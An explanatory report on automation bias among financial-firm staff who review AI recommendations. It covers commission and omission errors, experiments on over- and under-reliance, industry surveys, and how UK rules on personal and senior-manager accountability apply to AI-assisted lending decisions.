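# Automation bias and personal accountability among staff who use AI in financial firms

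## What are automation bias and personal accountability?

Automation bias is the tendency to let an automated recommendation replace one's own checking and judgement. Much of the early research studied pilots. The bias now matters to banks, insurers, brokers and asset managers because their staff increasingly make decisions with AI recommendations. Regulators and firms respond partly by training these staff and partly by telling them they remain personally accountable, meaning the decision is still theirs and they may have to answer for it.

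For example, a loan officer at a bank opens a café owner's application for a £20,000 loan and sees the AI scoring system's recommendation, "approve". The file also contains his application form, six months of bank statements and a credit report. He gives his monthly income as £4,000 on the form, but the statements show about £2,600 coming in. The officer has a few minutes before the next file. She reads the recommendation, glances over the form and signs.

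She is the reviewer, the member of staff who sees the AI's output and makes or approves the decision. Her bank has a human in the loop, which means a person must approve or can change each AI-assisted decision. Refusing the loan would have been an override, a decision that departs from the AI's recommendation.

### Commission errors and omission errors

The officer made a commission error when she signed, because she followed a wrong automated recommendation although other information contradicted it. An omission error is missing a problem because the automated system did not flag it. Suppose the credit report lists a second loan that the café owner left off his form. The scoring system normally puts a warning on such files, but this time it shows none. An officer who takes the missing warning for a clean record, and therefore doesn't open the credit report, makes an omission error.

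Commission errors can be common even among experts when the stakes are high. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) describes a 1992 experiment in which Kathleen Mosier and colleagues gave pilots a simulated engine fire. Some pilots used an automated checklist that wrongly advised them to shut down the engine that was not burning. Three quarters of them did so, compared with one quarter of the pilots who used a traditional checklist.

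The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) defines automation bias as relying too much on automated outputs while discounting information that contradicts them. Jovchevski and colleagues add that someone with the reviewer's expertise must have been able to recognise the conflict with reasonable effort. If the workload made checking unreasonable, they do not count the error as automation bias. The officer's few minutes are enough to compare two income figures in one file. If the statements were in another system that took ten minutes to open, the fault would lie mostly with whoever set her pace of work. In *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, also looks for causes in technical design and organisations as well as in users.

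People can also show automation bias after seeing evidence against the system's output. Jovchevski and colleagues call it strong automation bias when a person consults the contrary evidence and understands it but follows the system anyway. In weak automation bias, which they liken to negligence, the person never consults that evidence. Their example of the strong form is a loan officer who judges a small-business applicant with irregular but legitimate income "likely creditworthy", though without much confidence. The AI labels the applicant high-risk. The officer knows that the system's data contain too few people with that kind of income, but he defers to it because it has generally served him well.

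One objection is that a person who doubts his own judgement is sensible to defer to a usually accurate system. Jovchevski and colleagues reply that trust should depend on how well the system actually performs, and that the officer had a specific reason to trust it less on this applicant. They also cite an experiment by Rosbach and colleagues in which 28 pathology experts made 560 estimates of tumour cells with AI help. In 67 cases the experts replaced their own assessment with the AI's, which improved the estimate 29 times and made a correct one wrong 38 times. The 29 improvements give the objection some force, since the good and bad changes may well have felt alike at the time, but deferring still did harm slightly more often than it helped.

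### Over-reliance and under-reliance

Over-reliance is accepting AI advice that is wrong, and under-reliance is rejecting AI advice that is right. A loan officer can make either mistake, or can correctly accept right advice or reject wrong advice.

| | The AI's "approve" is right | The AI's "approve" is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **She signs** | Correct acceptance | Over-reliance |
| **She refuses the loan** | Under-reliance | Correct override |

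These terms describe results, whereas automation bias describes a habit of mind, so one can occur without the other. An officer who signs every "approve" recommendation without reading it shows the bias even when every recommendation is right. An officer who reads the whole file carefully but accepts a bad recommendation because the applicant's statements were well forged has over-relied in the table's sense, without any bias.

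Agreement between a reviewer and an AI system is, by itself, weak evidence that the reviewer used judgment. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed 22 experiments that measured reliance on AI, and they point out that people who simply go along with a highly accurate system will score well without having judged anything. If a bank's system is right on 95 files in 100, an officer who accepts every answer without reading the files will also be right on 95. Researchers use the term "appropriate reliance" for the ability to tell correct advice from incorrect advice and to act accordingly.

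### Complacency and algorithm aversion

Complacency is closely related to automation bias. In automation research, it means a drop in monitoring. People who leave a task to a machine notice fewer of its malfunctions than people who do the task by hand. Automation bias affects the decision that follows. If the loan officer stops opening bank statements after two hundred sound recommendations, she is already complacent, whatever the next file contains. The bias produces an error when a bad file arrives and she signs it. Jovchevski and colleagues accept that their weak form overlaps with complacency, and the two would be hard to separate in daily work.

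Algorithm aversion is the opposite of automation bias. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015), in *Algorithm Aversion*, found that people avoided a statistical algorithm especially after seeing it perform, even when they had seen it beat a human forecaster. They lost more confidence in the algorithm than in a human who made the same mistake. A loan officer who saw the scoring system miss one major fraud might override it for months and turn away sound borrowers.

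Some experiments can measure both automation bias and algorithm aversion. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) asked 236 cadets at the US military academy to identify a target, gave them advice from either an algorithm or a human analyst, and then let them change their answer. Someone who drops a right answer for the algorithm's wrong advice shows automation bias, and someone who keeps a wrong answer despite its right advice shows aversion. The cadets trusted the algorithm more appropriately than 702 members of the public of similar background. Kahn and colleagues suspect that the cadets' training helped but say they cannot prove it. They also note that a person free of automation bias need not be averse to algorithms, so a firm that reduces automation bias does not necessarily increase aversion.

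### An experiment with and without the aid

In *Automation*, a final report to NASA's Ames Research Center, Skitka tested whether automation makes people miss things or whether they would miss them anyway through ordinary inattention. Skitka gave people the same events with and without an automated aid.

In the first of five studies, 80 undergraduates each flew eight simulated flights of a little over eight minutes. They used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target, and pressed the correct button whenever the aircraft passed a marked point on a map or a gauge went into the red, which happened 100 times in all. Half the students had an aid meant to announce each event and tell them what to do. It missed six events and gave a wrong instruction on six others, so its alerts and its directions were each 94 per cent reliable. Skitka told these students that the aid could fail and that the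 gauges and the map were always right. Afterwards, all of them remembered that the instruments were accurate.

Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six events that it did not announce, while students without it missed 0.18. Skitka counted an event as missed only if the student did nothing, so pressing the wrong button counted as noticing it. (Her discussion gives accuracy on these events as 65 per cent with the aid, which looks like a slip, since missing 2.44 of six leaves 59 per cent and her other totals agree with that figure.) Students with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of its six wrong instructions, even though they knew that the instruments contradicting it were correct. Only one student followed none of the wrong instructions, and nearly a quarter followed all six.

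On average, the students guessed that the aid was about 82 per cent reliable, well below its true reliability. Those who agreed that it let them "off-load responsibility" for the tasks made more errors of both kinds. This correlation comes from 39 people who answered a questionnaire after the flights, and it cannot show whether the feeling or the errors came first. Still, it is an early hint that people's sense of who is responsible for checking is related to how well they check.

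The aid still helped overall. Students who had it responded correctly to 88.67 of the 100 events, compared with 83.68 for students without it. On the 88 events where the aid worked properly, the scores were 83.03 with it and 71.85 without. By subtraction, the scores on the other 12 were about 5.6 with the aid and 11.8 without. If people went on behaving in the same way, the aid would stop improving the total score once it failed on roughly one event in five. This calculation treats all mistakes as equally costly, which they seldom are in lending, where one bad loan can wipe out the profit on many good ones. At the error rate in the experiment, though, taking the aid away would have made the students less accurate, and telling them to distrust all its recommendations might have done the same. The sensible aim is for reviewers to keep following the right recommendations and catch more of the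 wrong ones.

The undergraduates' joystick tasks were very different from credit staff's work on files, and the aid was simple automation rather than AI. However, automation bias does not seem to depend on doing several tasks at once. Jovchevski and colleagues cite a review by Lyell and Coiera that found it in single tasks such as reading scans for cancer. Bengio and colleagues report a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people did an annotation task with AI suggestions. Participants were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when the correction took extra effort. Bengio and colleagues add that the size of the bias seems to vary with the task, the interface and accountability.

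### Responsibility, accountability and liability

In everyday speech, people often use "responsible", "accountable" and "liable" interchangeably. Responsibility is the duty to carry out a task or make a decision. The loan officer is responsible for the café owner's application because her job is to decide on it. Accountability is having to explain and justify a decision to someone who can impose consequences for it. The loan officer is accountable if the head of credit can call her in two months later, ask why she signed, and withdraw her authority to lend. If nobody ever reviews her decisions, she is responsible for them but not accountable.

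Legal liability is exposure to a legal penalty or a claim for damages. If the bank had wrongly refused the café owner, he would normally bring his complaint against the bank, which might have to pay even if no one there ever questioned the officer. Conversely, the officer could lose her bonus over a loan that broke no law.

Accountability also differs in what the bank judges. Under process accountability, it judges how the officer reached her decision, including which documents she opened, whether she compared the two income figures, and what she wrote down. Under outcome accountability, it judges how the decision turned out, which here means whether the café owner repaid. He may well repay, as people with modest incomes often do, and the officer would then pass an outcome review but fail a process review because she signed without reading. The reverse happens to a careful officer whose borrower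 falls ill and defaults. Loans take months or years to go wrong, so an outcome review may come long after the officer has forgotten the file. Experiments can test whether either kind of review makes people check more carefully.

### Who may have to answer

Several people and organisations may have to answer for different parts of one signed decision. The officer answers for how she handled the file. Her line manager answers for the conditions she worked under, such as how many files she had to clear in an hour and whether anyone checked a sample afterwards. A senior manager may answer for the lending business as a whole, including the decision to show staff an AI recommendation. In Britain, the Senior Managers and Certification Regime makes named senior managers answerable for areas of a financial firm and sets conduct rules for most other staff. The firm answers to its customers and its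 regulator. The vendor that built the scoring system answers mainly to the bank, under their contract, for whether the product performs as promised.

Which decisions reviewers expect to justify can affect what they do, even without automation bias. Jovchevski and colleagues cite a survey of Canadian judges and lawyers, many of whom did not think risk-assessment tools especially reliable but preferred to use them because this lowered their own professional risk. Jovchevski and colleagues do not class this as automation bias, because these professionals deferred to the tools without trusting them. A loan officer has the same reason to accept a tool's recommendations if a manager questions every override but never questions an acceptance.

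## How much do staff in financial firms over-rely on AI?

Surveys show that many financial firms use AI in lending, fraud detection and customer service, but they don't measure how often staff accept wrong recommendations. The experiments that come closest to measuring this tested people outside their real jobs, with mixed results. In one, participants missed about two thirds of the errors that they needed to understand reporting rules to spot. In another, bankers and recruiters ignored much of the AI's advice, although most of them would have earned more by following it.

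### Which decisions staff make with AI

The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, a research centre at Cambridge University's business school, surveyed 352 financial firms between October 2025 and January 2026 for *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026). The sample included 203 fintechs (young firms built around technology) and 149 traditional institutions such as banks and insurers. Four in five firms were at least piloting AI. The table shows the share of firms at each stage for uses that can give staff a recommendation or a draft.

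| Use | Pilot or in development | Fully deployed |
|---|---|---|
| Customer support and servicing | 46% | 27% |
| Fraud detection | 28% | 29% |
| Credit risk and underwriting | 28% | 26% |
| Money-laundering and identity checks | 28% | 24% |
| Investment research | 34% | 18% |
| Payments monitoring | 25% | 22% |
| Professional financial advice | 21% | 7% |
| Claims management | 18% | 7% |

In fraud and money-laundering work, a system typically flags a payment or a customer, and an analyst decides whether to dismiss the alert or investigate. Underwriters see a risk score or a proposed price, and claims handlers see an estimate of a claim's value or a warning that it looks suspicious. Advisers, research analysts and customer-service staff more often receive text, such as a suggested portfolio with reasons, or a draft research note or client letter.

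Claims work looks rare in these percentages partly because most of the firms surveyed are not insurers. Firms took part voluntarily and reported on their own use of AI, and the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance warns that those keenest on AI may have been more likely to reply. More than a third of the firms had 50 employees or fewer. The percentages are also not a measure of how many staff review AI output, because a fully deployed fraud system may block card payments without anyone checking.

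Another 2026 survey produced a much higher figure for banks. *Banks expect to hand decisions to AI* (Gibson, 2026) reports that 299 of 300 banking leaders, from 31 countries, said their bank used AI in credit and risk decisions. FT Longitude carried out the research with SAS and Microsoft, which both sell AI to banks and benefit from the impression that every bank uses it. The two surveys are still compatible, because all of Gibson's respondents were bankers, whereas the Cambridge sample includes payment companies and asset managers that may make no loans.

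The figures also depend on what counts as AI. The 299 banks include those that use only older predictive models, and the Cambridge definition includes logistic regression, a statistical method that lenders have used for decades. Generative AI, which writes text, is newer. In the Cambridge survey 75 per cent of traditional institutions and 69 per cent of fintechs were at least piloting it, and 82 per cent of the banking leaders said their bank used it for decision-making. So most credit staff probably see some model's output, and a growing number have to check a written document as well as a score.

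### Checking a score and checking a text

If the system gives the café owner a 4 per cent chance of default, nothing in his file can prove that prediction wrong. Even a default would not, because some borrowers with a 4 per cent risk do default. The loan officer can check the inputs, such as which of his two income figures the system used, and consider whether the system left out something important. Beyond that, she can only compare the score with her own forecast.

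In *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks*, Ziadeh and Knoche (2025) call judgements about the future "prognostic" and judgements about verifiable present facts "diagnostic". Prognostic tasks are harder because the data never include everything that matters. Most of the studies they found reporting automation bias used prognostic tasks.

A generated text is easier to check in one way. If the AI writes a two-page credit memo about the café owner, the officer can check most of its statements one by one against the file. But there are many statements to check. Suppose a memo contains 30 factual statements and each independently has a 99 per cent chance of being right. The chance that all 30 are right is 0.99³⁰, or about 74 per cent, so roughly one memo in four will contain an error, and the officer does not know which memo or which sentence. She also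 has to notice what the memo leaves out, such as the café owner's second loan.

Well-written AI output may make over-reliance worse. In American Banker's *Another potential AI problem*, the consultant Leigh Coney argues that experts judge work quickly by recognising patterns, so they accept a document with the right structure, a plausible conclusion and a professional tone before analysing it. Ryan Hildebrand, chief innovation officer at Bankwell Bank in Connecticut, told the paper that the output is now so good that "it feels like the AI understands things better than we do", and that he could see where verification doesn't happen as it should. This is one executive's impression.

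Thorough checking can also cancel the benefit of using AI. Patrick Hall of the George Washington University School of Business gave American Banker a hypothetical example in which a system prepares loan documents in three minutes and a person then spends 11 hours verifying them. The bank would have done better without the AI. A manager who has promised that AI will save time therefore has a reason to hope that the checks are short.

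### Checking figures from emissions reports

*Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment whose task resembles the work of a research analyst who checks figures an AI has extracted from documents. This is the annotation experiment that Bengio and colleagues cite. The researchers recruited 2,784 people in the United States through Prolific, a website where people do short paid tasks. Each participant saw ten tables of greenhouse gas emissions from real company reports. Above each table was a statement such as "The 2020 Scope 3 emissions are 533, according to the AI", which the participant had to mark correct or incorrect. Scope 1 covers a company's direct emissions, scope 2 its purchased electricity, and scope 3 the rest of its value chain. The rules for a valid figure stayed at the bottom of every screen.

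Beck and colleagues wrote the statements by hand instead of using a working AI, so that they could control the errors. They copied four kinds of mistake that a language model had made in earlier work. They scored only the last seven tables, of which four had a wrong figure and three had a correct one.

Participants were far more reliable at matching a number to a table cell than at telling whether it was the number the reporting rules called for. They caught 82 per cent of errors in which the AI had garbled the digits, and about 77 per cent of those in which it had taken a real number from the wrong year or scope. They caught only 31 per cent of those in which the number was in the right place but broke the reporting rules. The gap is large, although the 31 per cent figure probably rests on very few tables, since each participant saw so few errors.

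Participants also rejected good suggestions. Only 21 per cent accepted the AI's figure in the table for the technology company BlackBerry, although it was right. Recognising this required knowing that companies can calculate scope 2 emissions in two different ways. The same lack of knowledge had led participants to over-rely on the AI in another table.

Overall, participants handled about two thirds of the suggestions correctly, which is only modestly better than rejecting every suggestion without looking. Four in seven suggestions were wrong, so rejecting them all would have scored 57 per cent and accepting them all 43 per cent.

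Beck and colleagues randomly varied three conditions:

- Half the participants had to type in the correct value whenever they marked a suggestion wrong. They flagged fewer suggestions and let more errors through, but they also rejected fewer correct figures, so accuracy barely moved (68 per cent against 66 per cent for the others).
- Half saw three correct suggestions at the start and half saw three wrong ones. This made no clear difference to how they treated the remaining seven.
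- Half could win a bonus of £0.75 if they finished among the most accurate tenth. It had no clear effect either.

The typing condition resembles a common setup in banks, where staff can accept a recommendation with a click but must give a written reason to override it. Beck and colleagues leave it to future research whether loan officers would behave the same way if rejecting a credit recommendation meant extra paperwork. The effect in their own study was weak, but participants only had to type one number.

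Beck and colleagues consider two explanations for the bonus result possible. The bonus may have been too small and too hard to win, or participants may already have been trying but lacked the knowledge to do better. If the second explanation is right, pressing people harder to check would have done little to reduce the errors that mattered most.

Attitudes to AI mattered more than any of the three conditions. A week before the task, 1,230 of the participants had answered six questions about AI and automation. Those with a more favourable view accepted more wrong suggestions, and sceptics were more accurate overall, even though they also rejected more correct figures. The experiment did not assign attitudes, so this is a correlation. More than half of the scored suggestions were also wrong, which favoured sceptics. With a system that is right 95 times in 100, general suspicion would lead to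 many more needless rejections for each error caught.

Two features of the study's design limit what a bank can learn from the detection rates (the share of wrong outputs that people caught). Half of Skitka's students worked without automated suggestions, but this study had no such group, so nobody knows how many errors the participants would have made unaided. Some of those who missed a breach of the reporting rules may not have understood the rules, in which case their answers would show over-reliance but not automation bias. The AI was also wrong far more often than a bank would tolerate in a working system. Hall thinks reviewers stop paying attention when they find nothing wrong day after day. If he is right, people who meet one error in a hundred files would catch a smaller share of errors than these participants did.

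### Bankers choosing between applicants

The European Commission's in-house science service, the Joint Research Centre, recruited 1,411 professionals in Italy and Germany for a study in the summer of 2023. Of these, 705 worked in banking and the rest in human resources. The study appears in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024) and in a longer report from the centre, *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (2025).

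To get borrowers whose behaviour they knew, the researchers first gave 528 members of the public 100 units of experimental money each, worth €4.30, which an investment turned into 300. Each borrower then chose how much to send back to the lender. The participants also added up numbers for five minutes, which served as the measure of job performance in the hiring version. The researchers used these results to train models to predict who would repay well and who would work well.

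Each banker then saw 12 pairs of applicants and chose one from each pair to lend to. The screen listed age, gender, nationality, education, income and an interview score. The bankers' pay depended on what one of their chosen borrowers had returned. A third of the professionals decided without AI. Another third saw grades from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, and the rest saw grades from a "generic" AI that used both and favoured men and Germans. Gaudeul and colleagues told participants which AI they had, and warned those with the generic AI that relying on it could lead them to discriminate.

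Participants followed the advice only loosely. Even when the AI graded the first applicant two points above the second, they chose the first only about 55 per cent of the time. They were no more likely to follow the fair AI than the generic one. Most would have earned significantly more by always following the AI. Because they departed from its advice so often, participants with AI help earned no more than those without it. Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that participants showed algorithm aversion rather than automation bias.

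The advice still changed who got the money or the job. Participants without AI somewhat favoured women. Those with the fair AI showed no such preference, and those with the generic AI discriminated against women. The generic AI also made participants less likely to choose Italian applicants. Both shifts happened even though participants knew how the system worked and rejected much of what it recommended. A bank whose staff often override the AI might therefore wrongly conclude that they are resisting its faults.

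"Algorithm aversion" may be too strong a term for what these participants did. People in the experiments by Dietvorst and colleagues avoided an algorithm they had watched perform, whereas participants here had no feedback on the AI's results or their own, and some complained about this in later interviews. Participants also doubted that an AI could grade an interview. A banker with no evidence that a system can predict generosity from age and income is not obviously irrational to rely on her own judgment, even if it costs her money.

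The experiment is also a poor test of whether professionals check the AI's work. Participants saw only six facts about each applicant, with no bank statement that could contradict the AI's grade. They could disagree with the grade, but they could not find a mistake in it as the officer with the café owner's file could. The results show how much advice sways professionals, not how often they detect its errors.

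In follow-up interviews and small workshops with 13 of the participants, the professionals said their role was to represent their employer's view, and they were unwilling to challenge its guidelines. When fairness conflicted with the company's interest, they put the company first. They also asked for clearer guidance on when to override the AI. The EU Policy Lab (2025), the part of the Joint Research Centre that ran the project, concluded that human oversight alone cannot prevent discrimination and may perpetuate it.

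### What bankers worry about

American Banker reports that Wolters Kluwer, which sells compliance products and information, asked 230 US bank professionals which "human-centric factor" posed the greatest risk to their AI safety framework. Automation bias was the most common answer (34 per cent), followed by misaligned incentives (27 per cent), a skills gap (21 per cent) and staff use of unapproved AI tools (17 per cent).

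The question covered only human factors, so respondents did not weigh automation bias against data leaks, cyberattacks or invented facts. The result therefore does not show that a third of bankers consider it their top AI risk. There were four possible answers, so random choice would have given each about 25 per cent.

In the Cambridge survey, which offered a much longer list of risks, 55 per cent of financial firms counted loss of human oversight among the main ones. More firms named data privacy (74 per cent) and unreliable outputs (70 per cent). Traditional institutions were more worried about loss of oversight than regulators were (60 per cent compared with 42 per cent).

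Elaine Duffus, a consultant at Wolters Kluwer, read her company's survey results as bankers saying that reviewers often defer to the AI and don't step in enough. The bankers may well believe this, but they were answering a question about what they feared. A banker could choose automation bias as a concern because she had caught colleagues signing without reading, or because she had just heard about it at a conference. And a bank whose reviewers miss half of all errors would have no reason to worry if nobody had noticed. So neither survey shows how often staff over-rely on AI.

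Duffus's explanation of why this happens is more useful. She expects staff to defer to the AI and say its output looks good if their bank rewards them for getting through a process quickly. A firm could check whether its own targets reward speed in this way.

### Experts doing their own kind of work

There is some reason to expect less automation bias among credit staff than among paid online volunteers. Ziadeh and Knoche compared studies in which people analysed data with AI help. Nine found automation bias and four did not. They then looked at who had taken part.

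Five of the studies that found the bias used workers on Amazon's online task marketplace, who judged matters in which they had no stake, such as whether a criminal would reoffend. Two more used people with relevant training but gave them unfamiliar work, for example medical students labelling articles by topic. Three tested experts on a task like their own, and these found much weaker evidence of the bias. All four studies that found no bias had also tested experts on familiar work. (Five, two and three make ten rather than nine, so the count is slightly off, but the pattern does not depend on one study.)

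The remaining seven studies tested experts in their own field. Three found a weak bias and four found none. Ziadeh and Knoche suggest that much of the bias in the other studies came from participants who had no incentive to review the advice properly. Online workers earn more by finishing quickly, whereas a doctor or a loan officer has reasons to care whether the answer is right.

Experts may instead catch more errors because they know enough to recognise them, as an emissions accountant would have recognised the figures that broke the reporting rules. Telling reviewers that they will have to answer for their decisions might help if motivation makes the difference, but if knowledge does, a firm would do better to train people in the subject or make sure that those who check credit memos have written some themselves. The studies cannot separate the two explanations because the experts had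 both more motivation and more knowledge.

Expertise has not always prevented over-reliance, as the pilots in Mosier's engine-fire experiment and the pathologists in Rosbach's show. Seven studies are also few, and none of them concerned finance. Experts may check more carefully when they know researchers are watching than they would after dozens of files on an ordinary day. The review gives good reason not to apply the rates from online experiments directly to underwriters or analysts, but much weaker reason to assume that underwriters are safe from over-reliance.

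### How little anyone has measured inside firms

Researchers have seldom studied reviewers at their real jobs. Züger and colleagues (2025), who examined the automation of credit lending, observe that the idea of a human in the loop is rarely based on a deeper empirical understanding of the people in that role, and they set out to identify the conditions that influence those people. HIIG, the Berlin research institute that ran the project, concludes that human judgement is indispensable in lending, particularly in ambiguous cases. This conclusion supports employing reviewers but does not establish how many wrong recommendations they catch.

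Ziadeh and Knoche found the same gap across fields. Only 12 of the 41 papers they examined had tested a system with the domain experts it was meant for.

Banks' accounts of their own controls suggest that few could supply the missing numbers. In the survey Gibson reports, 18 per cent of banks had fully working governance processes for AI, and 19 per cent monitored their models in real time for drift, a loss of accuracy as conditions change. Drift monitoring tracks only the model, so it would not detect a reviewer who signed every recommendation unread. In the Cambridge survey, about two thirds of firms did not monitor their AI for bias or discrimination. In the same survey, 55 per cent found it hard to measure AI's value to them, which makes it unlikely that they had counted the errors their reviewers let through.

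A bank also needs to know which recommendations were wrong to calculate a detection rate, and its ordinary records often do not show this. If the officer overrides an "approve" and turns the café owner down, the bank never learns whether he would have repaid. If an analyst dismisses a money-laundering alert, the bank usually hears no more unless the police or a regulator comes back to it. Press reports cannot supply the rate either, because they cover only errors that somebody noticed and disclosed. A bank can easily count how often its staff disagree with the AI, but without an independent check it cannot tell how many of those disagreements were right, or how many wrong recommendations staff accepted.

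## Who must answer for an AI-assisted decision under financial regulation?

Financial regulators treat a decision made with AI as the firm's own decision. In Britain, the employee who made it and the senior manager above her may have to answer too, but only if their own conduct fell short of a reasonable standard. Regulators have said little about what that standard requires when an AI system has done most of the work. There is also little evidence that the threat of a personal penalty makes people check more carefully, rather than take fewer deliberate risks.

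### The employee who signed

Suppose the loan officer works for a British bank and the café owner is a sole trader. UK law treats most business loans of up to £25,000 to sole traders as consumer credit, so his £20,000 loan comes under the lending rules of the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which supervises how financial firms treat their customers. Those rules require the bank to reasonably assess whether he can afford the repayments. The FCA's guidance adds that an applicant's own statement of income is not generally enough without independent evidence. The bank had that evidence in the file, but the officer did not read it.

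The conduct rules in the Senior Managers and Certification Regime apply to almost everyone at the bank except support staff, such as caterers and security guards. They require the officer to act with due skill, care and diligence. The FCA's Consumer Duty requires firms to deliver good outcomes for retail customers. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard points out that where the duty applies, senior managers, like other staff, must personally act to deliver those outcomes.

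Under the FCA's Handbook, a loan officer who approves a bad loan breaks a conduct rule only if she acted deliberately or fell below the standard that would be reasonable in all the circumstances. The AI's "approve" is one of those circumstances, but it doesn't settle the question. She would struggle to defend following the AI despite conflicting income figures (a commission error) if she had time to compare them, but would have a better defence if the bank had allowed her only thirty seconds. Missing an undisclosed loan that the AI didn't flag (an omission error) would be easier to defend if she had been taught that the system always flags such loans.

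The FCA is unlikely to pursue an employee over one loan. Her bank is more likely to give her a written warning or cut her bonus. If it does so because she broke a conduct rule, it must tell the regulator. The bank must also train her in how the rules apply to her job. If her job could seriously harm customers or the firm, the bank must certify every year that she is fit to do it.

### The senior manager above her

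The bank's head of lending never saw the café owner's file, but he may still have to answer for the decision under the duty of responsibility in section 66A of the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000. To penalise him, the FCA must show that the bank broke a regulatory requirement, that he was responsible for managing the activity in which the breach happened, and that he did not take the steps a person in his position could reasonably be expected to take to prevent it.

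One unread file is weak evidence on the first point, since a bank with a sound lending process can still make a mistake. Several hundred would be much stronger evidence that the bank was not assessing affordability at all.

Each senior manager has a statement of responsibilities, which the firm gives to the regulator. AI can make these statements harder to apply. The head of lending runs the department that uses the scoring system, but the chief operating officer may have bought it and the chief risk officer may have approved it. Addleshaw Goddard note that many people may help approve, introduce and monitor a tool. The FCA and the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks for safety and soundness, do not want a separate senior manager for AI. Addleshaw Goddard expect attention to fall on the chief operations function in many firms, because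 it normally covers technology. The person in that role may know whether the software works but not whether loan officers read the files.

Under the "reasonable steps" test, the FCA compares what a senior manager did with what a competent senior manager would have done at the time, in the same position and circumstances. A manager is therefore not liable merely because something went wrong in his department. Parliament planned to make senior managers prove that they had taken reasonable steps, but it dropped that plan before the duty took effect in 2016, so the regulator must prove that they did not.

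Senior managers also have their own conduct rules, one of which requires them to delegate only to an appropriate person and to oversee that person's work effectively. The rule is worded for a human delegate, but a head of lending who introduces a scoring system in effect delegates part of the work to software. Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) describes a November 2026 speech on this kind of delegation by Jonathan Hall, an outgoing member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee. Hall said that AI agents (systems that can carry out a series of actions by themselves) might bring a "new age of delegation", but that the risk of a delegate acting against the wishes of the person in charge was an old one. He stressed governance, transparency and accountability rather than calling for new rules.

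The regime is also changing. In its *Reforming the Senior Managers Certification Regime Consultation Response*, the UK government restates that it and the regulators aim to halve the regulatory burden while keeping individual accountability robust. The FCA (2026) introduced the first changes on 24 April. These were mostly administrative, such as extending the validity of criminal records checks from three months to six. Broader reforms need legislation.

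### How much must a senior manager understand?

The Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2023) reports that respondents to a discussion paper thought existing governance structures and the Senior Managers and Certification Regime were sufficient to deal with AI risks. *FCA Urged To Clarify AI Rules For Senior Managers* (Davidson, 2026) reports that by January 2026 lawyers were calling on the FCA to close gaps that could leave senior managers liable for AI failings. HCR Law asked whether a senior manager can decide how to use a tool if she understands its purpose and main features but not its more complex workings.

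The Treasury Committee, a cross-party group of MPs, put similar questions to the regulators in *Artificial intelligence in financial services* (2026), published on 20 January. Reuters' *Britain needs 'AI stress tests' for financial services, lawmakers say* (2026) reports that the MPs urged the regulators to abandon a "wait and see" approach. They asked the FCA to publish guidance by the end of the year on how consumer protection rules apply to AI and how much senior managers must understand about the systems they oversee. A&O Shearman's *UK Treasury Committee report expresses concern over current approach to AI* adds that the committee wanted the guidance to be comprehensive and practical, and to cover the level of assurance expected from senior managers. The guidance should therefore tell a head of lending how much evidence he needs before he can reasonably believe that the system and its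 reviewers are working.

In March the FCA agreed to share examples of good and poor practice. These can help managers, but the committee had asked for more.

Sheldon Mills, an executive director of the FCA, led a review of how AI might affect retail finance by 2030. The FCA published it in July as *AI and the future of retail financial services (The Mills Review)* (2026). Skadden's *FCA's Mills Review Charts a Course for AI-Enabled Retail Financial Services* (2026) explains that the review divides the human's role into five levels, based on how much work the AI takes over. The right-hand column applies these levels to lending.

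| Human role | What the AI and the human do | At the loan officer's desk |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | AI assists on request | She asks the AI to summarise the bank statements |
| Collaborator | Both plan and act together | They draft the credit memo between them |
| Consultant | AI leads and the human guides it | The AI runs the assessment and she advises it on irregular income |
| Approver | AI prepares and the human signs off key steps | The AI recommends "approve" and she signs |
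| Observer | AI carries out approved actions and the human monitors | The AI grants loans within set limits and she watches the results |

The review judged the overall regulatory framework sound. According to the legal blog Regulation Tomorrow (2026), it found that people generally consider the senior managers' rules robust where AI supports human decisions. It expected difficulties as systems become more autonomous and opaque, because identifying who was responsible and keeping meaningful human control may become harder. It also suggested that clearer guidance on reasonable steps could make firms more confident about using advanced AI. CMS's *The Mills Review* notes that respondents asked for no AI-specific rule changes, but that how to apply "reasonable steps" remained an open question.

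The review may understate the risks of AI that only supports human decisions. The officer who signed the café owner's loan was formally an approver, so the rules make it easy to identify who took the decision. But she did less than the review's observer role requires, because she neither checked the file nor monitored the results. Human control can therefore disappear well before a firm gives its AI any formal autonomy.

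Most British firms' AI is still at the stage where the review found the rules robust. A survey published by the Bank of England and the FCA in October 2026 found that 80 per cent of the 105 firms that answered in full had deployed AI agents, according to Legal 500. These firms mostly used agents to support decisions that humans made and carried out, and only 2 per cent reported agents with broad autonomy. The survey doesn't cover the whole sector, but it suggests that staff who rely too much on recommendations are a more immediate problem for the regime than systems that act alone.

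The FCA answered the committee on 19 October. Its *AI in financial services* (2026) gives examples of good practice and areas for improvement, drawn from the FCA's supervision, industry contacts and testing programmes. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *FCA Publishes Good And Poor Practice And Sets Out Its Latest Thinking* (2026), the FCA publication contains 20 short case studies and creates no new requirements. It covers AI that staff use to support their decisions, whether the firm built the tool, bought it or uses it as part of another system. That includes the loan officer's scoring system.

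Mondaq's *UK FCA Guidance On AI In Financial Services* (2026) reports the FCA's view that senior managers need not be experts in a model's technical detail but must understand enough to oversee and challenge its use in their area. The FCA considers it good practice for them to take responsibility for the risks from the design stage onwards. National Law Review's *AI in UK Financial Services* adds that they should seek information and expertise where they need it. In one example of poor practice, firms introduced AI tools before deciding who would govern them, and when risks emerged, staff had no clear way to escalate them or challenge a decision.

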